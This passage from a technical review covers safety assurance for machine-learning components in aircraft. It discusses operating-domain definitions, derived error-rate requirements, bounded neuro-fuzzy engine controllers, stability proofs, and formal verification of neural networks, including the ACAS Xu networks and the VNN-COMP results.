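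In one example, a learned component is specified to work during takeoff, at speeds up to Mach 0.4 and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet. The developers have too little data from below sea level, so they restrict the network itself to altitudes at or above sea level. Heavy cargo aircraft can exceed Mach 0.4 during takeoff. Unless the designers meant to exclude these aircraft, the specification lacks a requirement for higher speeds, and they may not discover the omission until the component is in service.

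A missing parameter is harder to find than a wrong range. If the domain covers only speed and altitude, a takeoff in unusually warm air can produce inputs that look normal but require a different response. Kaakai and colleagues warn that a run-time monitor may not detect such cases either. If engineers had known which feature to monitor, they would have included it in the domain.

A description of the operating domain needs enough detail to reveal hazards, but each added attribute multiplies the combinations to analyse. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an office robot whose domain lists "walls" but not what they are made of, although some sensors cannot detect translucent ones. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026)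 reports that EASA wants evidence that the domain has no safety gaps. The paper suggests dividing the domain into small boxes and checking how much data each contains, but ten parameters with ten intervals each would already give ten billion boxes.

Werner (2025) notes in *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations* that EASA specifies certain properties of an operating domain but no method or format for defining one. Werner proposes a method.

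### Requirements on data and error rates

For a neural network, data requirements partly fill the role of low-level requirements under DO-178C. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, summarises EASA's objectives, which require data to be complete, accurate, correctly labelled and suited to the operating domain. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) gives an example from vision-based landing. The researchers defined a domain in which the runway is fully visible and removed training images outside it. They also kept all images of a runway in either the training set or the validation set, so that near-copies would not appear in both.

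However, data requirements are only a loose substitute for low-level requirements. A reviewer can check code against a low-level requirement, but two networks trained on the same flawless data can respond differently to a new image. Developers therefore also need performance requirements, which they should derive from the hazard.

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, derives requirements for a camera system that warns pilots when a taxiing airplane approaches a no-entry sign. The pilot is still the main safeguard, so a malfunction counts as minor. Pai starts from the target for that severity and works down a fault tree, which allows the learned component a failure probability of 0.0002, or two missed signs in 10,000 taxi operations.

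The network examines 12 images, and the system confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6. The system therefore misses the sign if detection fails in 7 or more. If each image fails independently with probability p, the chance of missing the sign is

P = sum over i from 7 to 12 of C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i images fail. At p = 0.124 the result is almost exactly 0.0002. Pai requires p to be at most 0.1, which brings the result down to about 0.00005. The gap between 0.1 and 0.124 then leads to a data requirement. For there to be at most one chance in a thousand that the measured error rate is off by more than 0.012, half the gap, developers need 26,393 independent samples from representative conditions.

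Pai gives reasons for treating the images as independent, but the argument depends heavily on this assumption. Consecutive images show the same sign in much the same light. If all 12 images always failed together, for example because of glare, the chance of missing the sign would be 0.1, or 500 times the budget.

### Hazards from accurate outputs

The safety assessment must also cover problems that are particularly troublesome in learned components. One is poor robustness, when a small change in the input, such as slight blur, causes a large change in the output. Another is out-of-distribution input, which differs from the training data but may still produce a plausible answer. These are causes, and the failure condition is their effect on the aircraft, such as guidance towards the wrong runway position without any warning. Analysts can give that effect a severity and a target, just as they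 would for the effect of a broken sensor. *Safety Process for AI-based Application* (Dalla Corte, 2026) adapts the standard safety process in this way and applies it to a runway alignment system. It adds exposure to data outside the operating domain and a measure of how often outputs exceed an acceptable threshold.

In *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, Smith, Denney and Pai (2020) classify the ways a learned component can contribute to a hazard. They consider whether the component performs as developers expected and whether its output is accurate, meaning close to the correct answer or to the best answer by the measure used in training. Most of their examples come from road vehicles.

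| | Accurate output | Output with error |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected performance** | A car correctly locates lane markings, but they are old ones that no longer apply | Sensor errors that developers did not allow for make a lane boundary seem too far away |
| **Unexpected performance** | A drone banks left to avoid a collision, as training rewarded, when the rules of the air require it to bank right | A car fails to detect a pedestrian in dark clothing against a dark background |

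A conventional failure analysis could easily miss hazardous outputs that are accurate, because no component has failed. The drone takes an action its training rewarded, but the pilot of the oncoming aircraft obeys the rules and banks right, so both aircraft turn towards the same side. Higher accuracy would not remove this hazard. Smith and colleagues suggest representing known hazardous conditions in the training data and penalising them in the score that training optimises. They don't claim their classification is complete.

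### What the analysis can miss

No hazard analysis can show that it found every hazard. Other researchers had already analysed the no-entry warning system, a small system with one simple job, but when Pai returned to it, their analysis turned out to contain a mistake. They had treated a missing alert as equivalent to the loss of the alerting function. An alert can fail to appear while the whole system is running, so a missing alert is a separate failure condition.

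Hazard analysis is harder in open environments. Hawkins and colleagues state that nobody can specify every scenario in a complex, open environment, so the operating domain may contain hazardous scenarios that nobody has assessed. They recommend that experienced people with different roles review the scenarios with the help of simulations, and that developers compare the list with data from systems in operation. These checks reduce the number of unassessed scenarios, but developers still can't tell how many remain.

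Analysts also cannot prove that the requirements express what people wanted, even when the requirements are complete. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) describes an unusual case of a complete requirement. Networks compress simplified collision-avoidance tables, which give the correct advice for every combination of inputs on a grid. Each network must match its table at every point, and the researchers can check all the points and store a correction wherever a network is wrong. But people still had to decide what the tables should recommend, including how to weigh unnecessary alerts against the risk of a collision.

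Most learned controllers have no such table. An engine controller could keep the required 6.6% surge margin on every flight and still give a pilot too little thrust to avoid another aircraft. Testing it against that requirement would not reveal the problem.

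## Fuzzy and neuro-fuzzy controllers designed to stay within limits

Once engineers have derived limits from a hazard analysis, they need a controller that cannot exceed them as it learns. Fuzzy controllers suit this purpose because their output is an average, which never exceeds the largest value being averaged. But a controller can stay within every output limit and still make an engine oscillate, so these limits are only part of a safety argument.

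### Fuzzy schedules on a simulated jet engine

Engine controllers rely on schedules, which set a quantity according to engine speed. Chipperfield, Bica and Fleming (2002), in *Fuzzy Scheduling Control of a Gas Turbine Aero-Engine*, replaced the schedules of a Rolls-Royce Spey with fuzzy rules and tested them on a detailed computer model of the engine. The Spey's conventional controller sets fuel flow from the difference between the demanded and actual speed of the high-pressure compressor. How strongly it responds to that difference depends on the compressor's speed. Engineers calculate the response strength at several design points and interpolate linearly between them, which may not match the engine's behaviour between those points. The guide vanes rest against one end-stop below 78% speed and the other above 91%, and move in proportion to speed between the two.

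The team replaced five schedules: two for fuel, two for the exhaust nozzle and one for the vanes. The replacements needed 18 rules and 33 membership functions in total, with only two rules for the vanes. At first the team designed the rules and functions by hand to imitate the original schedules. When the demanded speed jumped from 65% to 100%, the simulated engine responded in almost the same way with the fuzzy controller as with the original.

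A genetic algorithm then tuned the fuzzy version by repeatedly combining and altering the better controllers in a population of candidates. It scored them on nine objectives, including speed of response, thrust, temperature and the surge margin of 6.6%. No candidate met all nine. Thrust was involved in 67% of the conflicts between objectives, because controllers that produced more thrust tended to run the engine hotter or closer to surge.

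In a harsh final test, the demanded speed dropped from 85% to 55% and then rose to 100%. The tuned controller gave more thrust than the original throughout, settled sooner and overshot less. In a separate test of the transition from idle to normal running, it gave more thrust but had a slightly smaller surge margin.

That trade raises a concern for a safety argument. The algorithm treated the surge margin as one of nine goals, and the team based those goals on the old controller's performance, not on the engine's physical limits. The team kept the rules fixed during tuning because radical changes to a schedule could make the engine unstable. But Chipperfield and colleagues acknowledged that fuzzy control lacked formal guarantees of stability, performance and robustness, which was a particular problem for flight certification. Kurd and colleagues later objected that the method gave little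 or no assurance against hazards such as a sudden jump in a controller's output.

Neural networks had raised a similar issue. Nabney and Cressy's *Neural network control of a gas turbine* (1996) used several controllers on a simulated airliner engine to govern thrust and keep other engine variables in safe regions. Training a controller to keep a variable in a safe region does not guarantee that the variable will stay there. Kurd and Kelly wanted a controller that could provide this guarantee and still learn.

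### From the fuzzy self-organising map to the SCANN

Kurd and Kelly (2007), in *Using fuzzy self-organising maps for safety critical systems*, started from an existing neuro-fuzzy system. An ordinary self-organising map is a set of units, each holding one point in the space of possible inputs. For each training example, an algorithm finds the nearest unit and moves it and its neighbours on the map slightly towards the example. After many examples, the units gather where the data are dense.

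The fuzzy self-organising map replaces each unit with an if-then rule. The unit's point becomes the centre of the rule's membership functions, and the controller takes the usual weighted average of the rules' outputs. Further training adjusts the outputs and the edges of the membership functions to reduce the error.

Without restrictions, this training could create hazards. An engine spends most of a flight in cruise, so rules that follow the data might cluster at cruise speeds and leave a gap at a speed the engine rarely runs at. A few misleading examples could also shift a rule's output to a dangerous value.

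Kurd and Kelly therefore derived safety requirements from a hazard analysis of the map and expressed them as constraints on it. They called the result the Safety Critical Artificial Neural Network (SCANN). Kurd and colleagues describe the constraints as barriers that allow an action only when it meets conditions engineers set beforehand. As in their lifecycle, learning in service may change the numbers inside the rules but not the limits on them.

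The weighted-average formula indicates what constraints of this kind have to do. The table applies it to a controller with one input.

| Failure mode | How training could cause it | Constraint that removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Output outside the safe region | A rule's output drifts too high or too low | Lower and upper limits on each rule's output |
| Missing output | Neighbouring membership functions shrink apart until no rule fits | Neighbouring functions must overlap |
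| Sudden change in output as the input changes | The overlap narrows to a sliver | A minimum overlap, together with the limits on outputs |
| Output where there should be none | A rule spreads to inputs it was never meant for | Outer limits on the edges of each membership function |
| Hazardous forgetting | New examples undo safe behaviour learned earlier | The same limits, enforced at every step of learning |

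A controller that satisfies the last constraint can still forget the best command for a given speed, but the command it gives instead will lie within the limits.

### Why limits on the rules limit the controller

Suppose the output sᵢ of each rule must stay between a lower limit aᵢ and an upper limit bᵢ. In the weighted average that gives the command y, with weights wᵢ, replacing every sᵢ with its lower limit can only reduce the result, and replacing it with its upper limit can only raise it. So

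sum(wᵢ aᵢ) / sum(wᵢ) ≤ y ≤ sum(wᵢ bᵢ) / sum(wᵢ)

Rules with zero weight drop out, which means that only the active rules matter at any given input.

This argument depends on the weights not being negative. With weights of −0.5 and 1.5, outputs of 0 and 10 would combine to give 15, which is higher than either. Ordinary neural networks can have negative weights, so limiting their individual units doesn't limit the network's output in this simple way.

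An invented schedule for inlet guide vanes shows how much the result is worth. It has two rules:

1. If compressor speed is near 75%, set the vanes to s₁ degrees, where s₁ must stay between 15 and 21.
2. If compressor speed is near 95%, set the vanes to s₂ degrees, where s₂ must stay between 0 and 6.

Between speeds of 75 and 95 percent, the fit of the first rule falls linearly from 1 to 0 while the fit of the second rises from 0 to 1. At a speed of n percent, the weights are w₁ = (95 − n) / 20 and w₂ = (n − 75) / 20, which add to 1. Training may change s₁ and s₂ but not the membership functions.

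| Compressor speed | Weights | Lowest possible command | Highest possible command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1 and 0 | 15° | 21° |
| 80% | 0.75 and 0.25 | 11.25° | 17.25° |
| 85% | 0.5 and 0.5 | 7.5° | 13.5° |
| 90% | 0.25 and 0.75 | 3.75° | 9.75° |
| 95% | 0 and 1 | 0° | 6° |

As long as the program enforces the limits, the command at 85% stays between 7.5 and 13.5 degrees whatever the controller learns. Bad data, a faulty learning algorithm or many hours of unusual flying could still produce a poor command within that range.

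The same algebra limits how sharply the command can change with speed. The command changes by (s₂ − s₁) / 20 degrees for each percentage point of speed. The steepest fall is 1.05 degrees per point, when s₁ = 21 and s₂ = 0, and the gentlest is 0.45, when s₁ = 15 and s₂ = 6. If the engine accelerates by 10 points per second, the command moves by at most 10.5 degrees per second, and an engineer can check whether the vane actuator can keep up.

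However, learning can also change the command. At a constant 75% speed, an update that changed s₁ from 21 to 15 in one step would shift the vanes by 6 degrees. A complete set of constraints would therefore also limit the size of each update.

Letting the membership functions adapt loosens the guarantee. If training can move each centre by up to 2 points, the weights at 85% may no longer be equal, and the range of possible commands there widens to between 6 and 15 degrees. The centres can also end up only 16 points apart, which raises the steepest slope to about 1.31 degrees per point.

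Without limits on the membership functions, the guarantee can fail. Suppose the first function shrinks until it ends at 83% while the second begins at 87%. Between those speeds both weights are zero, and the formula divides zero by zero. Depending on the code, the controller might stop, repeat its last command or send the vanes to an arbitrary position.

Closing the gap exactly would not be enough. If the two functions meet at 85%, the command jumps there from s₁ to s₂, by as much as 21 degrees. If they overlap only from 84% to 86%, the command makes the same change within 2 points of speed, so the slope can reach 10.5 degrees per point, ten times the original figure.

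These results apply to the command, not the engine's response. Determining whether 13.5 degrees is safe at 85% speed is part of the hazard analysis, not the algebra.

### Learning to follow a worn engine

In *Using Safety Critical Artificial Neural Networks in Gas Turbine Aero-Engine Control*, Kurd and Kelly (2005) applied their safety lifecycle to the SCANN as an engine controller, then ran the SCANN on a gas turbine model using their own simulation tool. They wanted to show that the approach was practical as well as safe. They reported that the SCANN could adapt as the engine degraded and was more cost-efficient than conventional approaches.

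In the vane example, wear might move the best angle at 85% speed from 10 to 12 degrees. A fixed schedule would stay at 10 until someone changed it, while a SCANN could learn the new value and stay within its limit of 13.5 degrees.

The bounds on the output follow from the algebra and need no simulation. The evidence that learning helps comes from simulation, so its strength depends on how closely the simulated wear resembles wear in a real engine, and a model can represent only the kinds of wear that its builders included. For later work, Kurd and colleagues used a model of a Rolls-Royce engine with settings for worn parts and actuator faults. That model is reasonable for comparing controllers, but success there is weaker evidence than a long trial on an ageing engine.

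### Too many limits to justify

The vane schedule has two rules and therefore four limits. Chipperfield and colleagues needed only 18 rules because each of their schedules used few sets and few rules. A controller that considers several inputs together needs a rule for every combination. With five membership functions on each of four inputs, such as speed, altitude, air temperature and thrust demand, it needs 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 rules. At two limits per rule, 1,250 numbers each need a justification from the hazard analysis. A fifth input would raise the count to 3,125 rules.

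This growth explains the difficulty that Kurd and colleagues acknowledged with controllers that have several inputs. Engineers could reduce the work, but the ways of doing so have drawbacks. They could set a single pair of limits for the whole vane controller, 0 and 21 degrees. It would be easy to argue that the output stays within these limits, but they would permit 21 degrees at 95% speed, where the hazard analysis allows only 6. Engineers could also divide one large controller into several small schedules, but none of these could respond to a combination of conditions that only the large controller would detect.

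Interaction between controllers also makes safe limits harder to set. A limit on fuel flow at 85% speed has to be safe for every vane angle the vane controller might set, from 7.5 to 13.5 degrees. If engineers give one controller more freedom to learn, they have to make the limits on the others more cautious.

Fixed limits can also become wrong. Suppose a bird strike damages the compressor and the engine now needs a vane angle of 16 degrees at 85% speed to avoid surge. The limit that protected the healthy engine keeps the controller from going above 13.5 degrees, so it cannot prevent the surge. Kurd and colleagues made this objection to their own earlier work, writing that under unexpected conditions the bounds "may instantly become invalid".

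They distinguished unexpected conditions from unknown ones. Badly overheated turbine blades are unexpected in a well-maintained engine, but an analyst can still imagine them before approval. Their proposal for changing the limits in flight covers such conditions, and they did not claim that it could handle damage nobody had thought of.

### Changing the limits in flight

The proposal has three layers of software. The bottom layer contains the adaptive controllers for fuel, vanes and nozzle, which report their own condition. The middle layer applies new settings and tracks whether they are still valid. The top layer chooses the objectives and searches for new settings.

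Kurd and colleagues chose to search with the kind of genetic algorithm that the Spey study had used on the ground. It would set all three controllers together, since separate searches could produce conflicting settings. To save time, it would start from a stored catalogue of emergencies and solutions, which could grow as the system found new ones in service. A "safety discriminator" would reject any candidate for which the engine model predicted too high a risk.

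Every solution would also be useful for only a limited time. If the model predicted that overheated blades would fail after a certain time, the software would have to find and apply a remedy before then.

Kurd and colleagues acknowledged that checking every solution against the model could take a long time. For example, a search through 50 rounds of 100 candidates, at a tenth of a second per candidate, would take 500 seconds, far longer than a pilot has to avoid a collision. Starting the search from the catalogue would help if the emergency resembled one of its entries.

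The dependence on the model is more serious. Even tiny changes in an engine can make a model of it inaccurate, and damage changes the engine when accurate predictions matter most. Kurd and colleagues suggested that machine learning could keep adjusting the model to match the engine. That might work, but the safety argument for the first learning system would then also have to show that the second had learned correctly from a few seconds of data.

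Changing the limits can be hazardous. If the permitted range at 85% speed suddenly moved from 7.5–13.5 degrees to 16–20, the vanes would have to jump. The York researchers proposed smoothing functions to spread such changes out, although the transition would have to finish within the life of the solution. They also recognised that several high risks might arise together and require incompatible actions.

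The proposal identifies a real weakness in fixed limits, but making them revisable gives up much of what made the SCANN attractive. A reviewer can verify by hand that a command stays between 7.5 and 13.5 degrees. To accept revisable limits, the reviewer would have to trust the sensors, the search, the model and the transition between settings. Fixed outer limits would recover some of the guarantee. For example, the software could be allowed to move the vane range only within 0 to 25 degrees.

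### Stable rules and unstable blends

Limits on commands do not prevent instability, in which small errors grow instead of shrinking. An engine's speed could swing up and down even while every fuel and vane command stayed within its range.

One way to study the problem is to describe the engine and its controller together in fuzzy rules. Each rule contains a linear formula for how errors change from one moment to the next near one operating point, and the blend covers the points in between:

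next x = sum(hᵢ Aᵢ x)

Here x is the list of errors, Aᵢ is the matrix in rule i, and the hᵢ are the rules' weights, scaled to add up to 1.

A blend of rules can be unstable even when each rule is stable on its own. An invented example with two errors, p and q, shows this. Under the first rule, the next p is three times the current q, and the next q is zero. Under the second, the next p is zero, and the next q is three times the current p.

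| Step | First rule alone (p, q) | Second rule alone (p, q) | Equal blend (p, q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 1 | 3, 0 | 0, 3 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2.25, 2.25 |
| 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 3.375, 3.375 |

Either rule removes both errors in two steps. Blended equally, they make the errors grow by half at every step.

Engineers can exclude this by finding a Lyapunov function, a single measure of total error that shrinks under every rule. A common choice is V(x) = xᵀPx, where P is a matrix that makes V positive for any nonzero error. Aᵢᵀ P Aᵢ − P must be negative definite for every rule i, so that V falls whatever the current error is. Computers can search for a suitable P efficiently.

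The proof resembles the one for output limits. The square root of V behaves like a length, and the length of an average is never greater than the average of the lengths. If every rule reduces this length to at most 90% of its previous value, so does every blend. The two rules in the table cannot share such a V, because their blend is unstable.

The condition holds for any weights, so training can reshape the membership functions without affecting stability, provided that at least one rule always applies and the formulas inside the rules stay fixed. If the formulas must change as well, engineers can add their extreme versions to the check as extra rules. Any formula that is an average of those extremes is then also safe.

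A single measure that works for all the rules is hard to find, and it gets harder as the number of rules grows. Failing to find one doesn't prove that the controller is unstable. Separate rules for the engine and the controller also multiply, so ten of each give up to 100 combinations. The proof applies to the fuzzy description of the engine, so engineers still have to show that the real engine stays close enough to that description.

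Chipperfield and colleagues mention a different approach, in which a supervisory layer monitors for the onset of instability and adjusts the controller in response. This approach doesn't require a common measure, but it acts only after instability has begun.

### Checking fuzzy controllers with solvers

Some properties are easier to check with an automated solver. An engineer writes the controller as a set of formulas and adds the negation of the desired property. The solver searches for values that satisfy all the formulas. If it proves that none exist, the property holds for every input in the stated range.

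An engineer can also treat the learned numbers as unknowns. For the vane schedule, the engineer could search for permitted values of s₁ and s₂ that give more than 13.5 degrees at 85% speed. None exist, so the limit holds for every setting that training could reach. If the requirement were at least 12 degrees at 80% speed, the search would find a counterexample, because s₁ = 15 and s₂ = 0 give 11.25 degrees.

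Fuzzy controllers are fairly convenient for this work. When the membership functions have straight edges and the controller multiplies degrees of fit, its output in each region between neighbouring centres is a polynomial or a ratio of polynomials. If only neighbouring functions overlap, the input space of the controller with 625 rules divides into 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 such regions, with at most 16 rules active in each. Examining them by hand would be tedious, but a computer can examine them one at a time.

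Verifying a controller is harder when the analysis includes the aircraft or engine. In 2017 Timothy Arnett, Brandon Cook and colleagues converted a fuzzy controller into polynomial pieces and checked it with a solver. They established that its commands always acted against the error, but their check of Lyapunov stability was inconclusive.

A controller that always pushes in the right direction can still cause instability by correcting too strongly. For example, if it subtracts three times the current error at each step, an error of 1 becomes −2, then 4, then −8. A proof about the controller alone can establish the direction of its commands, but proving stability also requires a reliable description of the system it controls.

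### How much readable rules help

Fuzzy controllers are reputed to be easier to certify than neural networks because people can read their rules, and the reputation is partly deserved. A specialist in compressor surge can read the rule for 95% speed, see that it permits up to 6 degrees, and object that 6 is too many.

Reading the rules is less informative after training. In the Spey study, the genetic algorithm changed the membership functions and scaling factors but not the rules, so the hand-designed and tuned controllers had identical rules yet handled the engine differently. In the controller with 625 rules, up to 16 contribute to each command, so an engineer cannot predict the command from any single rule. Both rules in the stability example are easy to read, but they are harmful only in combination.

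Computers can generate explanations along with fuzzy rules. Timperley (2015), in *The Integration of Explanation-Based Learning and Fuzzy Control*, developed a system that derives fuzzy rules for managing aircraft power from general strategies that a person supplies. On simulated flights, its throttle rules improved energy consumption. The learning method records the reasoning that led from a strategy to a rule. Timperley added safety-related knowledge to these records and turned them into skeleton safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation, aiming to reduce the work of maintaining a safety argument as the controller adapts.

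This could save engineers a lot of drafting, and it gives a reviewer a reason for each rule. But a reason for deriving a rule is not evidence that following it is safe. If the general strategy is wrong, or the safety knowledge leaves out a hazard, the system can produce a coherent argument for a dangerous rule. Timperley calls the cases skeletal, and they lack the evidence that an authority would most want to examine.

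Readable rules help most when engineers choose the limits and look for hazards, but the guarantees come from the controller's structure. If someone deleted every word from the vane schedule and left only its numbers, the command at 85% speed would still lie between 7.5 and 13.5 degrees.

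## Mathematical proof about trained neural networks

An ordinary neural network has no built-in limits like those of the vane schedule, so engineers who want a guarantee must prove it after training, for the weights training produced. They can do this because a network with frozen weights is a fixed formula, and a computer can work out what it does to a whole range of inputs at once.

### Bounding the output over a range of inputs

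Take a network with one input, two units and one output:

y = relu(x) + relu(−x)

Here relu (rectified linear unit) replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose x can be anything from −1 to 1, and the safety requirement is that y never exceeds 1.5. Testing a thousand values of x would leave the values between them untested.

The simplest method of proof is interval arithmetic, which passes a range through the network instead of a single number. When x lies between −1 and 1, relu(x) and relu(−x) both lie between 0 and 1. Adding the two ranges puts y between 0 and 2, which is correct but too loose to prove the limit of 1.5. The bound is loose because interval arithmetic treats the two units as independent, although y could reach 2 only if x were 1 and −1 at the same time.

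Splitting the range on the sign of x restores the connection. If x is between 0 and 1, the second unit outputs 0, and if x is between −1 and 0, the first unit outputs 0. In both cases y lies between 0 and 1. The two cases cover every input, so y never exceeds 1 and the requirement holds, which interval bounds alone cannot prove without a split.

The computation needed for splitting grows quickly with the number of units. Each unit is either active, passing its total on, or inactive, outputting zero. Once a solver has fixed the state of every unit, the network reduces to a linear formula that is easy to check, but each extra unit can double the number of combinations. Ten units have up to 1,024 combinations, and 300 units have up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that checking such properties is NP-complete, by showing how to encode any problem from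 a standard family of hard logic problems as a network. Any solver will therefore probably be very slow on some networks.

### How solvers avoid most of the cases

Many combinations are impossible. In the small network above, for example, the two units can't both be active. A good solver rules out such combinations without listing them individually.

Katz and colleagues built Reluplex, a solver that searches for a counterexample, much as solvers do for fuzzy controllers. In the small network, it would look for an x between −1 and 1 that makes y at least 1.5. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities. It has separate variables for each unit's total input and its output, and temporarily allows the output to differ from relu of the input. For example, it might start with x = 0 and an output of 1.5 from the first unit. This makes y large enough,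 but relu(0) is 0, so the values need correcting. Setting x to 1.5 would correct them but put x out of range. Reluplex keeps trying such corrections, and splits a unit into its active and inactive cases only after five attempts on that unit. If every case ends in a contradiction, the property holds.

As the search runs, Reluplex also narrows the range of values each unit can take. If a unit's total is always positive, Reluplex has only one case to consider for that unit. Katz and colleagues found that Reluplex often had to split only about a tenth of the units into cases, because the narrower ranges determined which case applied to the rest.

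Most of the best current solvers get further by using better bounds. They enclose each unit between straight lines instead of between two numbers. If a unit's total z can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, then

relu(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

In the small network l is −1 and u is 1, so relu(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and relu(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding these gives y ≤ 1, because the x terms cancel. Unlike intervals, the lines preserve the dependence of both terms on x, so they prove the limit of 1.5 without a split.

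The lines are still approximations. At x = 0, they allow each unit to output 0.5, although its true output is 0, and in a deep network such errors build up from layer to layer. When the bound is too loose, the solver splits the input range or the state of a unit and computes new bounds for each part. It discards the parts where these bounds prove the property and splits the rest again. This method, branch and bound, suits graphics processors because they can work on many parts in parallel.

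### The ACAS Xu networks

Researchers have tried most of these methods on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system compares the aircraft it protects (the ownship) with a nearby intruder and issues one of five advisories. "Clear of conflict" means no turn is necessary. The other four advise a weak turn (1.5 degrees per second) or a strong turn (3 degrees per second) to the left or right.

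The designers calculated the best advisories in advance, using a probabilistic model of encounters, and stored the results in a table. Christensen and colleagues put the raw results at hundreds of gigabytes. Even after the designers thinned the table by a factor of about 180, it took up more than 2 gigabytes, while the latest versions of one flight management computer have 512 megabytes of memory. Researchers therefore trained 45 networks to imitate the table, one for each combination of the previous advisory and nine values of the time left until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has 300 ReLU units. Its five inputs are the distance to the intruder, two angles and the two speeds. Its five outputs are scores for the advisories, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. All 45 networks fit in less than 3 megabytes.

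A lookup table has a finite number of entries, but a network also produces an output for every input in between. Katz and colleagues argued that the 1.5 million simulated encounters used in earlier testing could not rule out errors for those in-between inputs. They used Reluplex to check ten properties. The table lists seven of them, with the total time for each across all the networks checked.

| Property | Networks | Result | Time |
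|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set value | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advisory | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 each | Proved | 8 hours and 3.5 hours |
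| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| If vertical separation is large, the advisory is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
| If vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", the next is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False | 11 hours |

Reluplex also proved the other three properties, each for one network, and the slowest proof took 50 hours. Reluplex was still much faster than general-purpose solvers. It solved eight easier problems about the same networks in at most 93 seconds each, while the best general-purpose solver solved only three of them within four hours each.

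The counterexample to the last property in the table exposed a real error: the network's output did not match the lookup table it was supposed to imitate. Simulations had already suggested this mismatch, and the team planned to retrain the network.

Proof time depends heavily on how wide a range of inputs the proof covers. Katz and colleagues also checked whether small changes to an input could change the advisory. At one test point, Reluplex took about four hours to prove that no change of up to 0.1 in any input could do so, and six seconds for changes of up to 0.01.

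### The scale of proof in 2026

Developers of these solvers compare them in an annual competition. Eight teams took part in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), and eleven took part in 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three solvers answered all 186 ACAS Xu questions within the limit of 116 seconds per question. Many of the proofs took about two seconds. The questions covered the ten properties from 2017, with the first four now checked on all 45 networks.

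The competition also included larger networks and several aerospace tasks. The table shows the best result that any one solver achieved on each.

| Task | Size of network | Questions answered | Proved | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu advisories | 13,000 parameters | 186 of 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Estimating the remaining life of an aircraft component (Collins Aerospace) | 60,000 to 262,000 parameters | 62 of 62 | 45 | 17 |
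| Steering a taxiing aircraft from generated camera images | 203,000 parameters | 60 of 60 | 59 | 1 |
| A Collins Aerospace network with 1.2 million inputs | 1.8 million parameters | 6 of 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Recognising traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | 36 of 45 | 0 | 36 |
| Classifying photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million parameters | 18 of 18 | 18 | 0 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The VGG-16 questions concern small changes to individual photographs, sometimes to a single pixel, and such small regions leave few units undecided. The best solver failed to answer 22 of 60 questions about much less well-known image classifiers, a set that Ladner and colleagues chose to include many hard cases.

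Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, favour statistical estimates and argue that exact proof is impractical beyond a few thousand units. The VGG-16 results show that this claim is too broad, at least for small regions. It is fairer for harder questions, such as what fraction of a region violates a property, rather than whether any of it does. Calculating that fraction took hours for the ACAS Xu networks and exceeded a 24-hour limit on slightly larger ones. Levy and Perl also object that solvers need the network's weights, which commercial suppliers often keep secret. That should matter less in aviation, where a manufacturer seeking approval already has to disclose its design to the authority.

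Covering a whole operating domain is still much harder than proving selected properties. Christensen and colleagues describe earlier work that compared a network with the ACAS Xu table across the entire input space, for aircraft at the same altitude, each flying at one fixed speed. Even with those restrictions, the researchers had to check 304,000 boxes. They first used a fast bounding tool, then ran slower solvers, including Reluplex, on the boxes it left undecided. Where they could not confirm agreement, they stored the table's answer as a safety net.

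Solvers can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 entered in 2026 gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The overall winner made one such error and the worst solver made 955, mostly because of a late bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. A false claim of proof is more dangerous than a bad counterexample, because anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. On one set of 200 image questions, a solver called ACT reported 200 proofs and the overall winner reported 123. ACT may have a better method for those networks, but it made errors on other tasks. The winner's team had proposed these questions and had already removed most of those with counterexamples, so a false proof would probably have gone unnoticed.

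The second-placed solver, Vibecheck, made no errors. Two researchers produced it in two months using an AI coding agent. An authority would want better grounds for trusting any of these programs than a good competition result. For example, each solver could write out its proof so that a separate, simpler program can check it. The organisers hope to require this eventually.

### Why correct advisories can still lead to a collision

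Each of the ACAS Xu properties above concerns a single advisory, but safety depends on a sequence of advisories and on how the aircraft moves in response.

A network could satisfy the property that it always commands a turn when the intruder is directly ahead, yet still let the aircraft fly almost straight into the intruder. If the network alternated between "weak left" and "weak right" every second, every advisory would be a turn, but the aircraft's heading would only swing 1.5 degrees one way and then back again.

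Engineers could add a property that forbids such reversals, but the aircraft might still turn too late or turn into the intruder's path. With enough properties, they would be specifying the right advisory for every situation, as the original table was meant to do, and they would still have to show that following those advisories avoids collisions. The alternative is closed-loop analysis, which analyses the network and the aircraft's motion together.

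### Working backwards from a collision

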